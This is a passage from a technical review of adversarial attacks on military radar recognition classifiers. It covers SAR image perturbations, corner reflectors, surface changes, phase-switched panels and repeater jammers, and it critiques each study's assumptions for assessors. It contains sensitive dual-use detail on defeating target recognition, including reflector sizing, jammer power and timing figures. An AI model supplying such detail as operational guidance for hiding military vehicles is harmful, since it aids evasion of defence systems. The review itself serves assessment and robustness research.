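On AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, the perturbation's whole effect comes from its design, while on ShuffleNetV2 the design adds less than four percentage points to the effect of noise. Even that comparison favours the attack, because uniform noise has only a third of the power of a pattern that uses its full allowance at every pixel. When the researchers raised the noise limit to 24/255, noise fooled ShuffleNetV2 on 85.1% of images, still with less power than such a pattern at the original limit. The speckle-like noise cuts the universal perturbation's average success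 rate from 62.4% to 47.4%.

Averages also hide large differences in how well an attack works on different vehicles. When Peng and colleagues (2022) attacked AlexNet with 100 images of the ZSU-234 anti-aircraft gun, the network labeled 62 as T-72 tanks, 22 as ZIL-131 trucks and 4 as BMP-2 infantry vehicles. Other networks' errors also fell on a few labels, mainly BMP-2 and T-72, and images of those two vehicles mostly kept their correct labels. Such an attack would do little to hide a T-72, even if its average success rate were high.

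A perturbation over the whole image also has to line up with the part that the classifier receives. *ULAN* (Du, Bi and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by perturbing only the target region. The method used a heatmap from a surrogate model to find the vehicle, then trained a generator to produce one pattern of 44 by 44 pixels, a quarter of the area of the 88-by-88 input. The generator needed access to the victim network only during training. It reduced a VGG16 network's accuracy from 96.2% to 16.9%, while the best of three generators that covered the whole image reduced it to 10.5%.

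The smaller pattern remained much more effective when the researchers moved the crop. A ResNeXt50 network's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 41.6% under the whole-image attack but stayed at about 17% under the local attack. The pattern kept its place on the vehicle in this test, so the result covers cropping errors but not errors in placing an object. Du and colleagues also found that training on 50 images, five for each vehicle type, changed the results by less than five points. This matters for assessors who might rely on a shortage of data to stop an attacker.

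Kim, Han and colleagues warn that a perturbation limited to the vehicle can overfit the surrogate model and then fail to transfer to the victim model. Du and colleagues' results do not show whether this happens, because they trained their generator against the victim itself.

### Moving pixels instead of changing their brightness

Zhang and colleagues' own attack, SRAW, warps the image by moving nine control points, one at the centre of each cell in a three-by-three grid. One point lies over the vehicle and the other eight over the background. Moving a point drags the surrounding pixels smoothly with it. The attack repeatedly computes how the loss changes with the points' positions and moves them to increase the loss. The central point may move only slightly, while the others may move further. The attacker adjusts 18 coordinates instead of thousands of pixel values.

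When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, SRAW fooled the eight networks on an average of 78.6% of images, compared with 74.1% for the best of the other attacks in the study. The gap was wider on a defended ResNet. After adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training set, SRAW succeeded on 63.0% of images and PGD on 48.3%. When the defender compressed the images as JPEG files, the rates were 78.6% and 46.2%. Both defences deal mainly with small additions to pixel values, so a classifier that passes a PGD test may still fail when the geometry shifts.

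Zhang and colleagues concede that the warp would be difficult to produce physically, and suggest that false radar echoes might do it. An opponent would have to make the ground clutter appear to slide sideways in a coordinated way.

Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, also try to make edits less visible. They look for the best trade-off between misclassification and visual fidelity, using an object detector to find the point at which the perturbation becomes noticeable. At their chosen setting, classification accuracy falls to 28.8%. This would help an intruder if someone might inspect the edited files, but the changes are no closer to ones that a real object could make.

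### Are SAR classifiers unusually fragile?

Labelled SAR images are expensive and often secret, so researchers train networks with millions of parameters on very small datasets. The standard MSTAR training set has 2,747 images. A network can fit such a set partly by learning accidental details, including speckle, and *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) attributes the vulnerability of complex networks to adversarial examples to this kind of overfitting.

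Peng and colleagues (2024) cite earlier findings that SAR and photographic models are about equally vulnerable to white-box attacks. A model's complexity is a poor guide to its vulnerability. In one of their transfer tests, VGG16, which has 134 million parameters, failed on 21.5% of images, and AConvNet, which has 118,000 parameters, failed on 22.1%. ConvNeXt failed on 44.3%, although it has about a fifth of VGG16's parameters.

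Zhang and colleagues emphasize the sparsity of SAR images, which are mostly dark, monotonous ground. They argue that networks learn to rely on this background, and their heatmaps show the network attending more to the ground than to the vehicle. They say this reliance makes a network look robust, because an attacker needs more visible changes to alter its decision, but leaves it exposed to an attack on the background.

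Du and colleagues computed heatmaps for six networks and found instead that the influential pixels were concentrated on the vehicle. Their attack results are consistent with this, since perturbing the target region worked nearly as well as perturbing the whole image. SRAW's success does not show that classifiers rely on the background, because its smooth warp also disturbs the vehicle. The two groups used different networks and different heatmap methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Before attributing a particular classifier's failures to reliance on the background, an assessor should test for it directly, for example by removing the vehicle from the image.

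### An attacker with only simulated images

An army knows the shape of its own tanks and can simulate how they look to a radar. It can also learn the frequency, resolution and viewing geometry of an opponent's radar from intelligence and intercepted signals, but it is much less likely to have the opponent's images. Peng and colleagues (2024) tested attacks under these conditions, using the 1,345 pairs of simulated and measured images in SAMPLE.

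They trained a surrogate on the simulated images, used PGD to compute a perturbation for each one, and added it to the measured image of the same vehicle from the same angle. The victims were eleven networks trained on the measured images. The table gives the average share of images that they misclassified at 16/255. The first results column excludes cases where the surrogate and victim were the same network.

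| Surrogate | Trained on measured images | Trained on simulated images | Trained on simulated images, then enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.6% | 17.6% | 46.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.4% | 39.0% | 52.7% |

Without the enhancement, the attack's success rate falls by between a quarter and two-thirds when the attacker has no measured data. Earlier transfer studies, which trained the surrogate on the victim's own training data, therefore overstated the threat from an outsider. The enhancement recovers most of the loss without using any measured images.

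It does so by making the surrogate's gradients more likely to point the same way as the victims'. Let x be a simulated image, n random Gaussian noise, g the loss gradient of the original surrogate and g* that of the enhanced one. The cosine of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The estimate of transferability is

T = ½ [cos(g*(x + n), g*(x)) + cos(g*(x), g(x))]

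The first term is higher when gradients stay stable under small changes to the image, such as those between simulation and measurement. The second keeps the enhanced model near the original, whose gradients are already slightly aligned with the victims'. The attacker first fine-tunes the surrogate to raise the first term, then searches for the activation smoothness and internal branch weights that maximise T. Across 100 random settings of the fine-tuned model, T correlated at 0.94 with the actual transfer rate.

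A surrogate can recognise real vehicles better and still be less useful to the attacker. Training ResNet-18 with added noise raised its accuracy on measured images from 66.5% to 90.9%, but its transfer rate fell from 25.0% to 17.6%. The full enhancement lowered accuracy to 46.8% and raised transfer to 45.2%, averaged over five runs.

Peng and colleagues (2024) also used the scattering-model attack SMGAA, limiting the attacker to three simulated scatterers. On 100 images and four victim models, the average success rate was 26.25% with the ordinary surrogate and 35.25% with the enhanced one. The enhanced surrogate raised the success rate against every victim, by 7 to 13 percentage points. With 100 images, each victim's rate is uncertain by several points, and the comparison has no control with three scatterers in random positions.

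Uniform pixel noise at 16/255 fooled the eleven victims on 0.13% of images, so the perturbations' design accounts for nearly all of the main result. But the victims had trained on the same measured images that the researchers attacked, so they might behave differently on new images. The attacker also knew the exact viewing angle and had a perfectly aligned simulation. Transfer fell when the researchers trained surrogates and victims on separate random 70% subsets. Adding speckle to the simulated training images or blurring them made little difference, which suggests that the vehicle's structure matters more than realistic texture.

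### What an assessor can conclude

If a digital attack succeeds, an intruder with the same knowledge could change the label by editing stored images within the same limit. The result can also be used to compare classifiers, if the attack, images and limit are the same, and to identify which vehicle types a classifier mislabels first. It does not measure how often an opponent in the field would succeed.

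A failed attack supports a weaker conclusion than a successful one, because a different method or limit might have succeeded. An assessor who wants to cite the result as evidence of robustness should at least repeat the test with a stronger iterative attack, a warp, and bright additions as large as those a reflector would cause.

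## Changing the scene: reflectors, scatterers and transmitted echoes in SAR

An attacker who cannot edit the stored image has to change the echoes that form it. Researchers have proposed doing this with metal reflectors, different surface materials, electronically switched panels and transmitters that send false echoes. Lemeire and colleagues found only simulated tests of such attacks, so how far a result can be trusted depends on which parts of the real radar its simulation includes.

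### From object to pixel

Take a reflector on the ground, 4.5 km from an aircraft. In the radar that Lemeire and colleagues simulate, which resembles the one behind MSTAR, the reflector's effect reaches the image in four steps:

1. Echo. The radar sends a *chirp*, a pulse whose frequency rises steadily, here by 591 MHz over 5 microseconds. The echo returns about 30 microseconds later. The aircraft flies at 50 m/s and sends 1,200 pulses a second, so the distance to the reflector changes slightly from one pulse to the next.
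2. Demodulation. The receiver removes the 9.6 GHz carrier and stores each sample as a complex number, which records amplitude and phase. The phase turns through a full circle whenever the distance changes by half a wavelength, or 1.6 cm.
3. Focusing. The *range-Doppler algorithm* compresses each chirp into a short peak, which gives the distance. It then uses the change of phase from pulse to pulse to find the position along the flight path.
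4. Image. The processor discards the phase and keeps the magnitude of each complex pixel. The classifier receives these brightness values.

A small reflector appears as a peak about 0.3 m wide with fainter side lobes around it. The attacker can choose the peak's position and strength, but the radar's bandwidth and flight path determine its shape.

### Describing a reflector with seven numbers

Most designers of these attacks use a shortcut called the *attributed scattering centre model*, which represents an object as a few points or short lines that each return an echo. In the form given by *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, one scatterer seen at frequency f and viewing angle φ returns

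E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f_c)^α · exp[−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)] · sinc[(2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ₀)] · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

Here j is the square root of −1 and f_c is the radar's centre frequency. A is the strength of the echo, and the scatterer's position (x, y) sets the echo's phase. The exponent α depends on the scatterer's shape and is, for example, 1 for a corner reflector and 0 for a sphere. L and φ₀ are the length and orientation of a line-like scatterer such as a long edge, and γ describes how quickly a small scatterer's echo changes with angle. An inverse Fourier transform over the radar's frequencies and angles turns E into an image.

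Two of the seven numbers, α and γ, hardly matter to the attack. When the researchers varied them, the fooling rate did not change, whereas position, strength, length and orientation affected it. α has little effect because the radar's band extends only 3% to either side of the centre frequency, which keeps f/f_c close to 1. An attacker would therefore not need a material with an unusual frequency response.

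The model works over the few degrees that the radar covers while recording one image. The echo from a real corner reflector fades as the radar moves away from the reflector's axis, and disappears outside a sector of about 90°. An attack that treats A as a constant does not account for this change.

### Why the echoes add

At a wavelength of 3 cm, much shorter than most parts of a vehicle, the total echo is close to the sum of the echoes from the separate scatterers. Demodulation and focusing are linear operations, so the image of a sum is the sum of the images. A researcher can therefore compute an image of the reflector alone and add it to a measured image:

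image(vehicle and reflector) ≈ image(vehicle) + image(reflector)

This leaves out waves that bounce between the reflector and the hull, as well as any shadow that one casts on the other.

The equation also applies to the complex images, before the processor discards the phase. SMGAA, the attack in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples*, adds brightness values instead. Suppose the vehicle's echo in one pixel has amplitude 1 and the reflector's has amplitude 0.5. Adding brightness gives 1.5, but the real amplitude could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on the phase between the two echoes. Moving the reflector a quarter of a wavelength (about 8 mm) towards the radar changes the result from one extreme to the other. The error is small on dark grass, where the reflector's echo is much stronger than anything else in its pixel, but on the vehicle a reflector meant to brighten a pixel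 could darken it.

### How bright a 30 cm reflector is

The peak radar cross-section of a corner reflector with square plates of edge a is

σ = 12πa⁴/λ²

Lemeire and colleagues use reflectors with 0.3 m plates. At 9.6 GHz the wavelength is 3.12 cm, which gives a radar cross-section (σ) of about 313 m². A metal sphere would have to be 20 m across to return as strong an echo.

If grass has a cross-section of 0.05 m² per square metre of ground, a patch 0.3 m square has 0.0045 m², and the reflector is about 70,000 times stronger, or 48 dB. Anyone looking at an image of an open field would notice it. A reflector on a vehicle would be less obvious, because the vehicle has bright corners of its own. A smaller reflector also helps, because its cross-section is proportional to the fourth power of its edge length. Plates with 0.15 m edges give only about 20 m².

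MSTAR pixel values have no absolute scale, so Lemeire and colleagues had to choose how bright the reflector should be. They set its peak to half the brightest vehicle pixel, averaged over the vehicle types at their brightest angles. If pixel values represent amplitude, this choice implies a cross-section of about 1,250 m² for the brightest part of a vehicle. If that cross-section were actually 100 m², the reflector would be almost twice as bright as the vehicle instead of half as bright. A tester can find the correct brightness by putting a reflector of known size in a real scene.

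### Choosing where scatterers go

SMGAA, published in 2022, starts with a clean image and 100 random sets of scatterers, placed on the vehicle or in its shadow. It computes how the classifier's loss changes with each scatterer's parameters, then adjusts those parameters to raise the loss. The step sizes vary at random, and SMGAA accepts about half of the steps that fail to raise the loss, so that the search can move away from a poor solution. No scatterer may be brighter than the brightest pixel of the vehicle.

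When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, one scatterer fooled eight networks on an average of 53.7% of 1,000 MSTAR images. Two scatterers raised this to 77.1% and three to 87.2%. Three scatterers designed on one network fooled other networks on an average of 25.7% of images.

These bright spots survive image processing that removes faint pixel changes. After a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, the attack with three scatterers still succeeded on 62.7% of images, while PGD's success rate fell from 53.8% to 7.6%. However, the comparison matched the two attacks by average pixel change, which limited PGD to about 1.4/255, so its weak result after filtering is unsurprising.

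In a smaller test with one scatterer, the attack succeeded on 45.6% of images when the search began with the scatterer on the vehicle or in its shadow, and on 20.9% when it began in the background. A real reflector in the shadow would barely show, and the success rates do not separate the shadow from the vehicle, so they overstate what real reflectors could do by an unknown amount.

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, keep the scatterers on the vehicle. Their on-target scatterer attack, OTSA, raises the classifier's loss together with a position score for each scatterer:

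S(x, y) = min(Σ exp(−dₖ²/2s²), S_max)

The sum runs over the vehicle's pixels, dₖ is the distance from the scatterer to pixel k, and s is a small width. The score equals its maximum, S_max, everywhere on the vehicle, so only the classifier's loss influences the scatterer's position there. Outside the vehicle, the score drops, which pulls the scatterer back. Another advantage of fixing reflectors to the vehicle is that they travel with it, whereas the shadow moves whenever the radar looks from another direction.

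OTSA did better than SMGAA against nine networks on 100 images, but the comparison favoured OTSA. Ye and colleagues deleted every scatterer that was not on the vehicle before counting successes, although SMGAA had been free to put scatterers elsewhere. The test shows how much an attack can lose when it has to meet a physical limit it was not designed for. OTSA still requires a fixed viewing direction and a stationary vehicle.

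*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* describes a more recent attack with further limits. It keeps changes on the vehicle, bounds their strength by the radar's dynamic range and checks them in a simulation of the echo. The paper reports an average success rate of 35.8% over ten networks, well below SMGAA's figures, although the networks and the size of the changes also differ.

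SMGAA caps the brightness of its scatterers, which may also understate the threat from a reflector brighter than the vehicle. Software often scales an image by its brightest pixel, so such a reflector makes everything else darker. When the researchers let a single scatterer exceed the vehicle's peak by up to 1.5 dB, the average fooling rate rose from 45.6% to 79.3%. Careful placement might matter less with a reflector this bright, so a test should include one at random positions.

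### Changing the surface

In *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024) class SMGAA and OTSA as "pseudo-physical", objecting that they apply a scattering model to a finished two-dimensional image and never simulate a changed object in three dimensions. *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* similarly calls for designers to work out how a deployed device changes the imaging equations.

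*SAR-PATT* (2024) does simulate the object. It uses RaySAR, a program that follows rays from a radar to a three-dimensional model and back, then lists the points that returned an echo. The attack has three stages:

1. Adjust the strengths of as few points as possible until the classifier gives a wrong label.
2. Trace each adjusted point to a triangle on the vehicle's surface, and search for a scattering coefficient between 0 and 1 that would produce the new strength.
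3. Run RaySAR again with the altered surface and classify the resulting image.

Before the third stage, the attack's average fooling rate across six networks was 99.0% for a car and 77.1% for a jeep. After it, the rates were 97.9% for the car and 67.0% for the jeep. The altered vehicles exist only in RaySAR, although *SAR-PATT* describes the later figures as physical-world results.

The paper relates these differences to the number and size of the triangles. The car model has the most triangles and the jeep the fewest, so the success rate depends partly on how finely each vehicle was modelled. On a real car, an attacker would need to fit absorbing material or small reflectors in place of each altered triangle. The classifier was also trained on simulated images of the car, jeep and van but measured images of its ten other classes. It may have separated the two groups by features of the simulation,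 so it may not represent a working system well.

The changes transferred unevenly between networks. Before the third stage, changes designed on a VGG-16 network fooled the other five networks on an average of 77.5% of images. Those designed on ResNet-50 fooled SqueezeNet on 72.7% of images but ShuffleNetV2 on only 3.8%.

*SAR-AE-SFP* also alters a target's scattering properties. Its classifiers were trained and tested on simulated images, so its experiments do not show whether the changes would affect a classifier trained on measured data.

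Ruan and colleagues found that adding a corner reflector to a T-72 tank made the classifier err in 12.2% of cases, nearly always by labelling the tank a BMP-2. Changing the reflector's scattering coefficient raised the error rate to 72.2%, and changing its surface roughness raised it to 85.6%. The 12.2% rate suggests that a bright object near a tank is not enough to confuse the classifier. The higher rates are harder to use because someone still has to find a real surface that behaves like the chosen roughness setting.

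### Panels that modulate the echo

A *metasurface* is a panel of small elements that control how it reflects radio waves. One type, the *phase-switched screen*, reverses the phase of its reflection many times a second. This shifts part of the echo to other frequencies. Because the radar's processor uses frequency to calculate position, that part of the echo appears in the wrong place in the image.

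For the radar that Lemeire and colleagues simulate, a false return 3 m nearer or farther than the panel requires a frequency shift of

Δf = 2KΔR/c ≈ 2.4 MHz

where K is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises and ΔR is the change in distance. A false return 3 m to one side along the flight path requires a much slower modulation, about 2 Hz. To reach both, the panel has to combine fast switching within each pulse with slow changes from pulse to pulse.

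Lemeire and colleagues describe two simulated attacks of this kind. SAR-PeGA searches for a sequence of phase changes whose effect is closest to a precomputed universal perturbation. MIGAA switches the screens with rectangular waves and searches for settings that raise the classifier's loss. Both form the image with the range-Doppler algorithm. Lemeire and colleagues note that metasurfaces are still under development.

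Peng and colleagues (2024) suggest that such devices could reproduce their digital perturbations, which seems optimistic for a simple screen. A screen that switches regularly between two opposite phases sends about 40% of the reflected power to each side of the original frequency, so false returns come in pairs and one panel could at best approximate a digital perturbation.

Some attackers may want to remove echoes instead of adding them. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) design a patch that weakens part of the signal while limiting the energy of the change. The patch targets detectors, which find objects in a large scene. If the detector missed a vehicle, the classifier would not receive its image. They report that the patch transfers well between models.

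### Transmitting false echoes

A jammer can receive the radar's pulse, modify it and send it back. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues simulate such a jammer in *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. It divides the copied pulse into segments and changes their phases. The simulation adds the result to the vehicle's echo before forming the image. An evolutionary search then adjusts the jammer's energy and the area its false echoes cover, using the classifier's output to compare candidate settings.

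The attack succeeded on 71% to 99% of MSTAR images, depending on the network, and transferred to other networks at rates of up to 75.6%. It also fooled a MobileNetV2 network on at least 99% of images in an aircraft dataset, in all four combinations of transmitted and received polarisation. The echoes in these tests were simulated, so the results do not account for errors in a real jammer's timing or electronics.

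Power is a small obstacle. To imitate an object of cross-section σ at distance r, the jammer's transmit power times its antenna gain must be this fraction of the radar's:

σ/4πr²

For the 313 m² reflector at 4.5 km, the fraction is about 1.2 millionths. If the radar's power times gain is 1 MW, the jammer needs 1.2 W.

Timing the false return is harder, because a delay of 2 nanoseconds moves it by 0.3 m, roughly the width of one resolution cell. Electronics that take 100 nanoseconds to respond place it 15 m behind the jammer unless the jammer compensates, for example by shifting the frequency. Unlike a passive reflector, a jammer also transmits a signal that the radar's operator can detect and use to locate it.

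### When the viewing angle is unknown

The attacks differ in what the attacker must know before the radar arrives. This table leaves out the vehicle's shape, which every attack requires in some form.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| SMGAA | Adds scatterers on the vehicle or in its shadow | The classifier, the viewing angle and the clean image |
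| OTSA | Adds scatterers on the vehicle only | The same |
| SAR-PATT | Changes the surface material | The classifier and the imaging geometry |
| SAR-PeGA and MIGAA | Modulate the reflected signal | The radar's waveform and the viewing angle |
| Active jammer | Transmits modified copies of the pulse | The classifier's output, the radar's settings and the clean echo |
| SAIPAS | Adds corner reflectors on or near the vehicle | The classifier and the radar's settings, but not the viewing angle |

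Lemeire and colleagues published SAIPAS in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. They wanted one arrangement of reflectors that would work from any direction. Each reflector covers a quarter of a circle, so they used four, facing 90° apart. They then had to choose 13 numbers: the direction of the first reflector, and the position and tilt of each of the four.

For each candidate arrangement, they calculate how much energy each reflector returns at a given angle, including waves that bounce off one, two or three plates. They demodulate and focus the echoes, then add them to MSTAR images of the vehicle. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, searches for an arrangement that raises the classifier's average loss over images about 10° apart. They test the result on the remaining images.

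Vehicles in MSTAR images are not perfectly centred, so a fixed shift in pixels would put a reflector in a slightly different place relative to the vehicle from one image to the next. Lemeire and colleagues therefore fitted a box of constant size around each vehicle and positioned the reflectors relative to the box.

Their main target was AConvNet, the small SAR network from earlier tests. The average fooling rates over the ten vehicle types were:

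| Reflectors | Arrangement | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Random positions and tilts, facing 90° apart | 7.4% |
| 3 | Optimised | 40.7% |
| 4 | Optimised | 69.1% |
| 8 | Optimised | 82.2% |
| 4 | Optimised positions, fixed directions and tilts | 59.8% |
| 4 | Optimised, with each direction chosen separately | 47.3% |
| 1 | Optimised position, viewing angle known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| 1 | Optimised position, viewing angle known exactly | Up to 99.2% |

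The 99.2% rate comes from testing a single reflector on the same image the search used to place it. Lemeire and colleagues say only this setting matches the assumptions of earlier physical attacks. The high rates reported for those attacks may therefore fall sharply when the radar images the scene from a different position.

The gap between 7.4% and 69.1% is good evidence that the design matters, but the random control was weak. Its reflectors could be anywhere in the scene and at any tilt from vertical to horizontal, so some would hardly have faced the radar. A better control would keep them close to the vehicle and point them toward the radar. The 69.1% is also the best result from several search settings, which the researchers compared by the same fooling rate. The first settings they tried for the genetic algorithm gave 63.6%.

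"Unknown angle" mostly means an unknown direction around the vehicle. The radar's height barely varies for seven of the ten vehicle types, which have images from only two angles of incidence, 73° and 75°. All MSTAR images of a type in this test also show the same scene. A high rate on the test images therefore shows that the arrangement works between the angles used to design it, but gives little evidence of how it would work on another vehicle of that type or on different ground.

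Fewer training angles weakened the attack without stopping it. With images 90° apart, the fooling rate was still 37.0%.

How well the reflectors transferred depended on the surrogate network, so an attacker could not count on fooling an unknown classifier. Reflectors designed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet on 76.9% of images, a higher rate than on AConvNet itself. Those designed on the other surrogates were less effective when tested on different networks, and MobileNetV2 was the most resistant regardless of the surrogate.

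The SAIPAS simulation leaves out shadowing, so a reflector can contribute even when the vehicle would hide it from the radar. It also ignores waves that bounce between reflector and hull. The attacker needs accurate radar specifications and has to place and aim every reflector precisely. At some of the computed positions, a reflector might block a moving part or an optical sensor. If the vehicle moves relative to its background, someone has to realign the reflectors. SAIPAS removes one unrealistic assumption from earlier work, but it is still a simulated attack on a parked vehicle.

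### What has been measured

Lemeire and colleagues reported finding no validated flight test, and searches of papers in English and Chinese have found no measured attack since. Those searches could have missed a test on a rail-mounted radar or one published as metasurface research.

Measurements support parts of the simulation. The reflector model in SAIPAS builds on a method whose predictions closely match measured echoes, and the MSTAR images come from a real radar.

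RAND, a US research organisation, concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US defence applications than academic research implies. Its reasons include how much an attacker needs to know and how impractical many proposed methods are. SAIPAS weakens the first reason slightly, because the attacker no longer has to know the viewing angle but still has to know the radar and the classifier.

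A laboratory chamber could verify the reflector's strength, but few could fit the whole vehicle. An object of length D should be at least 2D²/λ from the radar to look as it does from far away, which is about 3 km for a 7 m vehicle at this wavelength. A radar on a rail avoids the need for this distance by focusing at short range. With the radar 50 m from the vehicle, a 2.6 m rail gives a resolution of 0.3 m along the rail, similar to MSTAR's. Mounting the radar and its rail on a roof 13 m above the ground would also reproduce MSTAR's shallow viewing angle of about 15°.

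The tester could then record the vehicle without reflectors, with reflectors in the computed positions, and with equally well-aimed reflectors in random positions. Turning the vehicle between recordings would test the other viewing angles. Unlike the published simulations, these recordings would include shadows and the interference between echoes from the reflectors and the hull.

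## Range profiles and micro-Doppler signatures

A range profile typically holds one or two hundred numbers, while a SAR image holds thousands, so an attacker has fewer values to control. But each number covers only a thin slice of the target, and a false echo in the wrong slice may have no effect. Attacks on range profiles therefore depend heavily on timing.

### How a profile forms and why it changes

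As in SAR, the receiver compresses the long echo of each chirp into a short peak for every reflector on the target. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, describe the output as a sum over the reflectors. With the round-trip delay written in full, it is

y(t) = Σ Aₖ B · sinc[B(t − 2Rₖ/c)] · exp(−j4πf₀Rₖ/c)

Here Aₖ is the strength of reflector k, Rₖ its distance, B the bandwidth and f₀ the carrier frequency. The sinc term places a peak at the reflector's distance, and the exponential sets its phase. Most classifiers receive only the magnitude of y.

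Echoes from reflectors in the same range cell reinforce or cancel one another depending on their phases, so a profile is very sensitive to viewing angle. For example, if two equal reflectors are the same distance from the radar and 10 m apart across the line of sight, turning the target by 0.04° brings one 7.5 mm closer than the other. At a wavelength of 3 cm, this reverses their relative phase, and a strong peak can vanish. After a turn of about 0.9°, the reflectors are 0.15 m apart in range and begin to form separate peaks at a bandwidth of 1 GHz.

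When the target's distance changes, the whole profile slides along the range axis, and doubling the distance cuts the echo's amplitude to a quarter. Recognition software usually compensates by aligning and scaling each profile before classification. A false echo stronger than the target could disrupt both steps, regardless of how the network was trained.

*High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab, 2026) tests how much viewing angle matters to a classifier. The best network identified which of 100 ships produced a single measured profile 64% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74% when the network was also given the angle between the ship's heading and the line of sight, and to about 67% when that angle was estimated from the ship's track. The tracks came from AIS, a system through which ships broadcast their positions, so a hostile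 ship could falsify this input unless the radar tracked it independently.

### The timing problem

A radar with a bandwidth of 1 GHz has range cells c/2B = 0.15 m deep. A radio wave crosses one and returns in 1 nanosecond, so a false echo has to arrive within about a nanosecond of its intended time.

A jammer can brighten an empty cell in a range profile with timing accurate to about 1 nanosecond. To darken a cell that contains a strong reflector, the false echo must have the same amplitude as the real one and the opposite phase. With a phase error φ, the remaining amplitude is 2 sin(φ/2) times the original, so an error of 30° leaves about half the echo and an error of 60° leaves all of it. At 10 GHz, 60° corresponds to 17 picoseconds, so darkening a cell requires timing about 60 times more precise than brightening one. The jammer would also have to know the phase of the target's own echo,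 which changes when the target turns even slightly.

A jammer mounted on the target moves with it, which keeps the spacing between real and false echoes nearly constant, but the jammer's electronics add a delay. For a chirp like the one Sun and colleagues simulate, which rises by 320 MHz in 100 microseconds, a frequency shift of 0.32 MHz would compensate for a delay of 100 nanoseconds. This correction requires knowing how fast the chirp rises, and it is harder if the radar varies that rate between pulses.

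### Attacks on every cell and on chosen cells

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, divide range-profile attacks into those that perturb every cell and those that perturb only some. The Robust HRRP Attack, from 2019, perturbs every cell. Its designers had full knowledge of the small convolutional network they attacked and aimed for any wrong label. They tested the attack on profiles of the Yak-42 airliner (about 36 m long), the An-26 transport (about 24 m) and the Cessna Citation S/II business jet (about 14 m). A classifier can separate these aircraft largely by length, so the attack's success on them is weak evidence of how it would perform on fighters that are similar to one another in size.

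Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition*, proposed four algorithms and tested them on real radar data:

- For any wrong label on one profile, a binary search finds the perturbation.
- For a chosen wrong label on one profile, the algorithm refines the perturbation over many iterations.
- For any wrong label on many profiles, it combines perturbations made for individual profiles into a universal one.
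- For a chosen wrong label on many profiles, it scales up a single perturbation made for one profile.

In tests, the perturbations did more damage than random noise, and the universal ones worked on new profiles and transferred to other models. A universal perturbation would suit a jammer better than one made for a single profile, but it would still have to line up with the profile after software alignment.

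A 2022 method based on deceptive jamming instead looks for the cells where the classifier is most vulnerable and places false echoes there. It was tested on four networks, with and without knowledge of the network under attack, using the same three aircraft as the 2019 attack. Gao and colleagues consider it more realizable than the others but point out that it ignores the target's orientation. This omission is serious because an aircraft turning at 3° per second rotates by 0.9° in 0.3 seconds, which may be enough to move reflectors near its wingtips into different cells.

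| Attack | Cells changed | Could a jammer produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust HRRP Attack (2019) | All | Unlikely, because it would need control of amplitude and phase in every cell |
| Huang and colleagues' four algorithms (2020) | All | Unlikely, for the same reason, though the universal versions need less advance information |
| Deceptive jamming of vulnerable cells (2022) | Selected | Plausibly, if the false echoes only brighten cells and the viewing angle holds steady |

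The first two rows list digital attacks. The last row is closer to a simulated physical attack, but a convincing test would pass the false echoes through a model of the jammer's delay, bandwidth and phase errors, then vary the target's angle.

### Repeater jamming as a control

A jammer can also distort a profile without any information about the classifier. In *interrupted-sampling repeater jamming*, the jammer records a short slice of the radar's pulse, sends the slice back, and repeats this until the pulse ends. This creates a series of false targets.

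The radar can delete the samples in which jamming is strongest, but it loses the same parts of the real echo. Because a chirp's frequency rises steadily, regular gaps in time become regular gaps in frequency. Sun and colleagues show that the remaining signal produces shifted copies of the true profile:

y′(t) = Σ A′ · y(t − n/T_f) · sinc(nτ_f/T_f)

The sum runs over all whole numbers n, T_f is the spacing of the gaps in frequency, τ_f is the width of each surviving piece, and A′ is an amplitude. If the jammer records and transmits for 3.2 microseconds each, then with the chirp above the copies lie 7.3 m apart, and the nearest ones have 64% of the true profile's amplitude. For an airliner nearly 40 m long, the copies overlap with the real peaks.

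Sun and colleagues added simulated jamming of this kind to measured profiles of five types of civil aircraft. Five existing networks trained on 15 jamming settings scored between 88% and 95% on those settings, but 72% to 82% on six settings left out of training. Sun and colleagues' own network, which also receives a description of the distortion, scored 97% on the training settings and 89% on the others.

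The existing networks lost 13 to 19 points of accuracy under the unfamiliar settings, even though nobody had chosen those settings to mislead them. The success of an adversarial attack with false echoes should therefore be credited to its design only if it beats ordinary repeater jamming of equal power. The comparison also needs a classifier trained with jamming. According to *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), most range-profile recognition methods assume little or no interference in the input, and a classifier built on that assumption could fail under either kind of signal.

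### Micro-Doppler classifiers

Micro-Doppler classifiers detect patterns of movement over time. In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024) studied networks that recognise six human activities, including walking, falling, drinking and picking up an object. They converted 1,752 radar recordings into plots of frequency against time, each with 128 by 128 points, and trained two networks with different designs on the same data.

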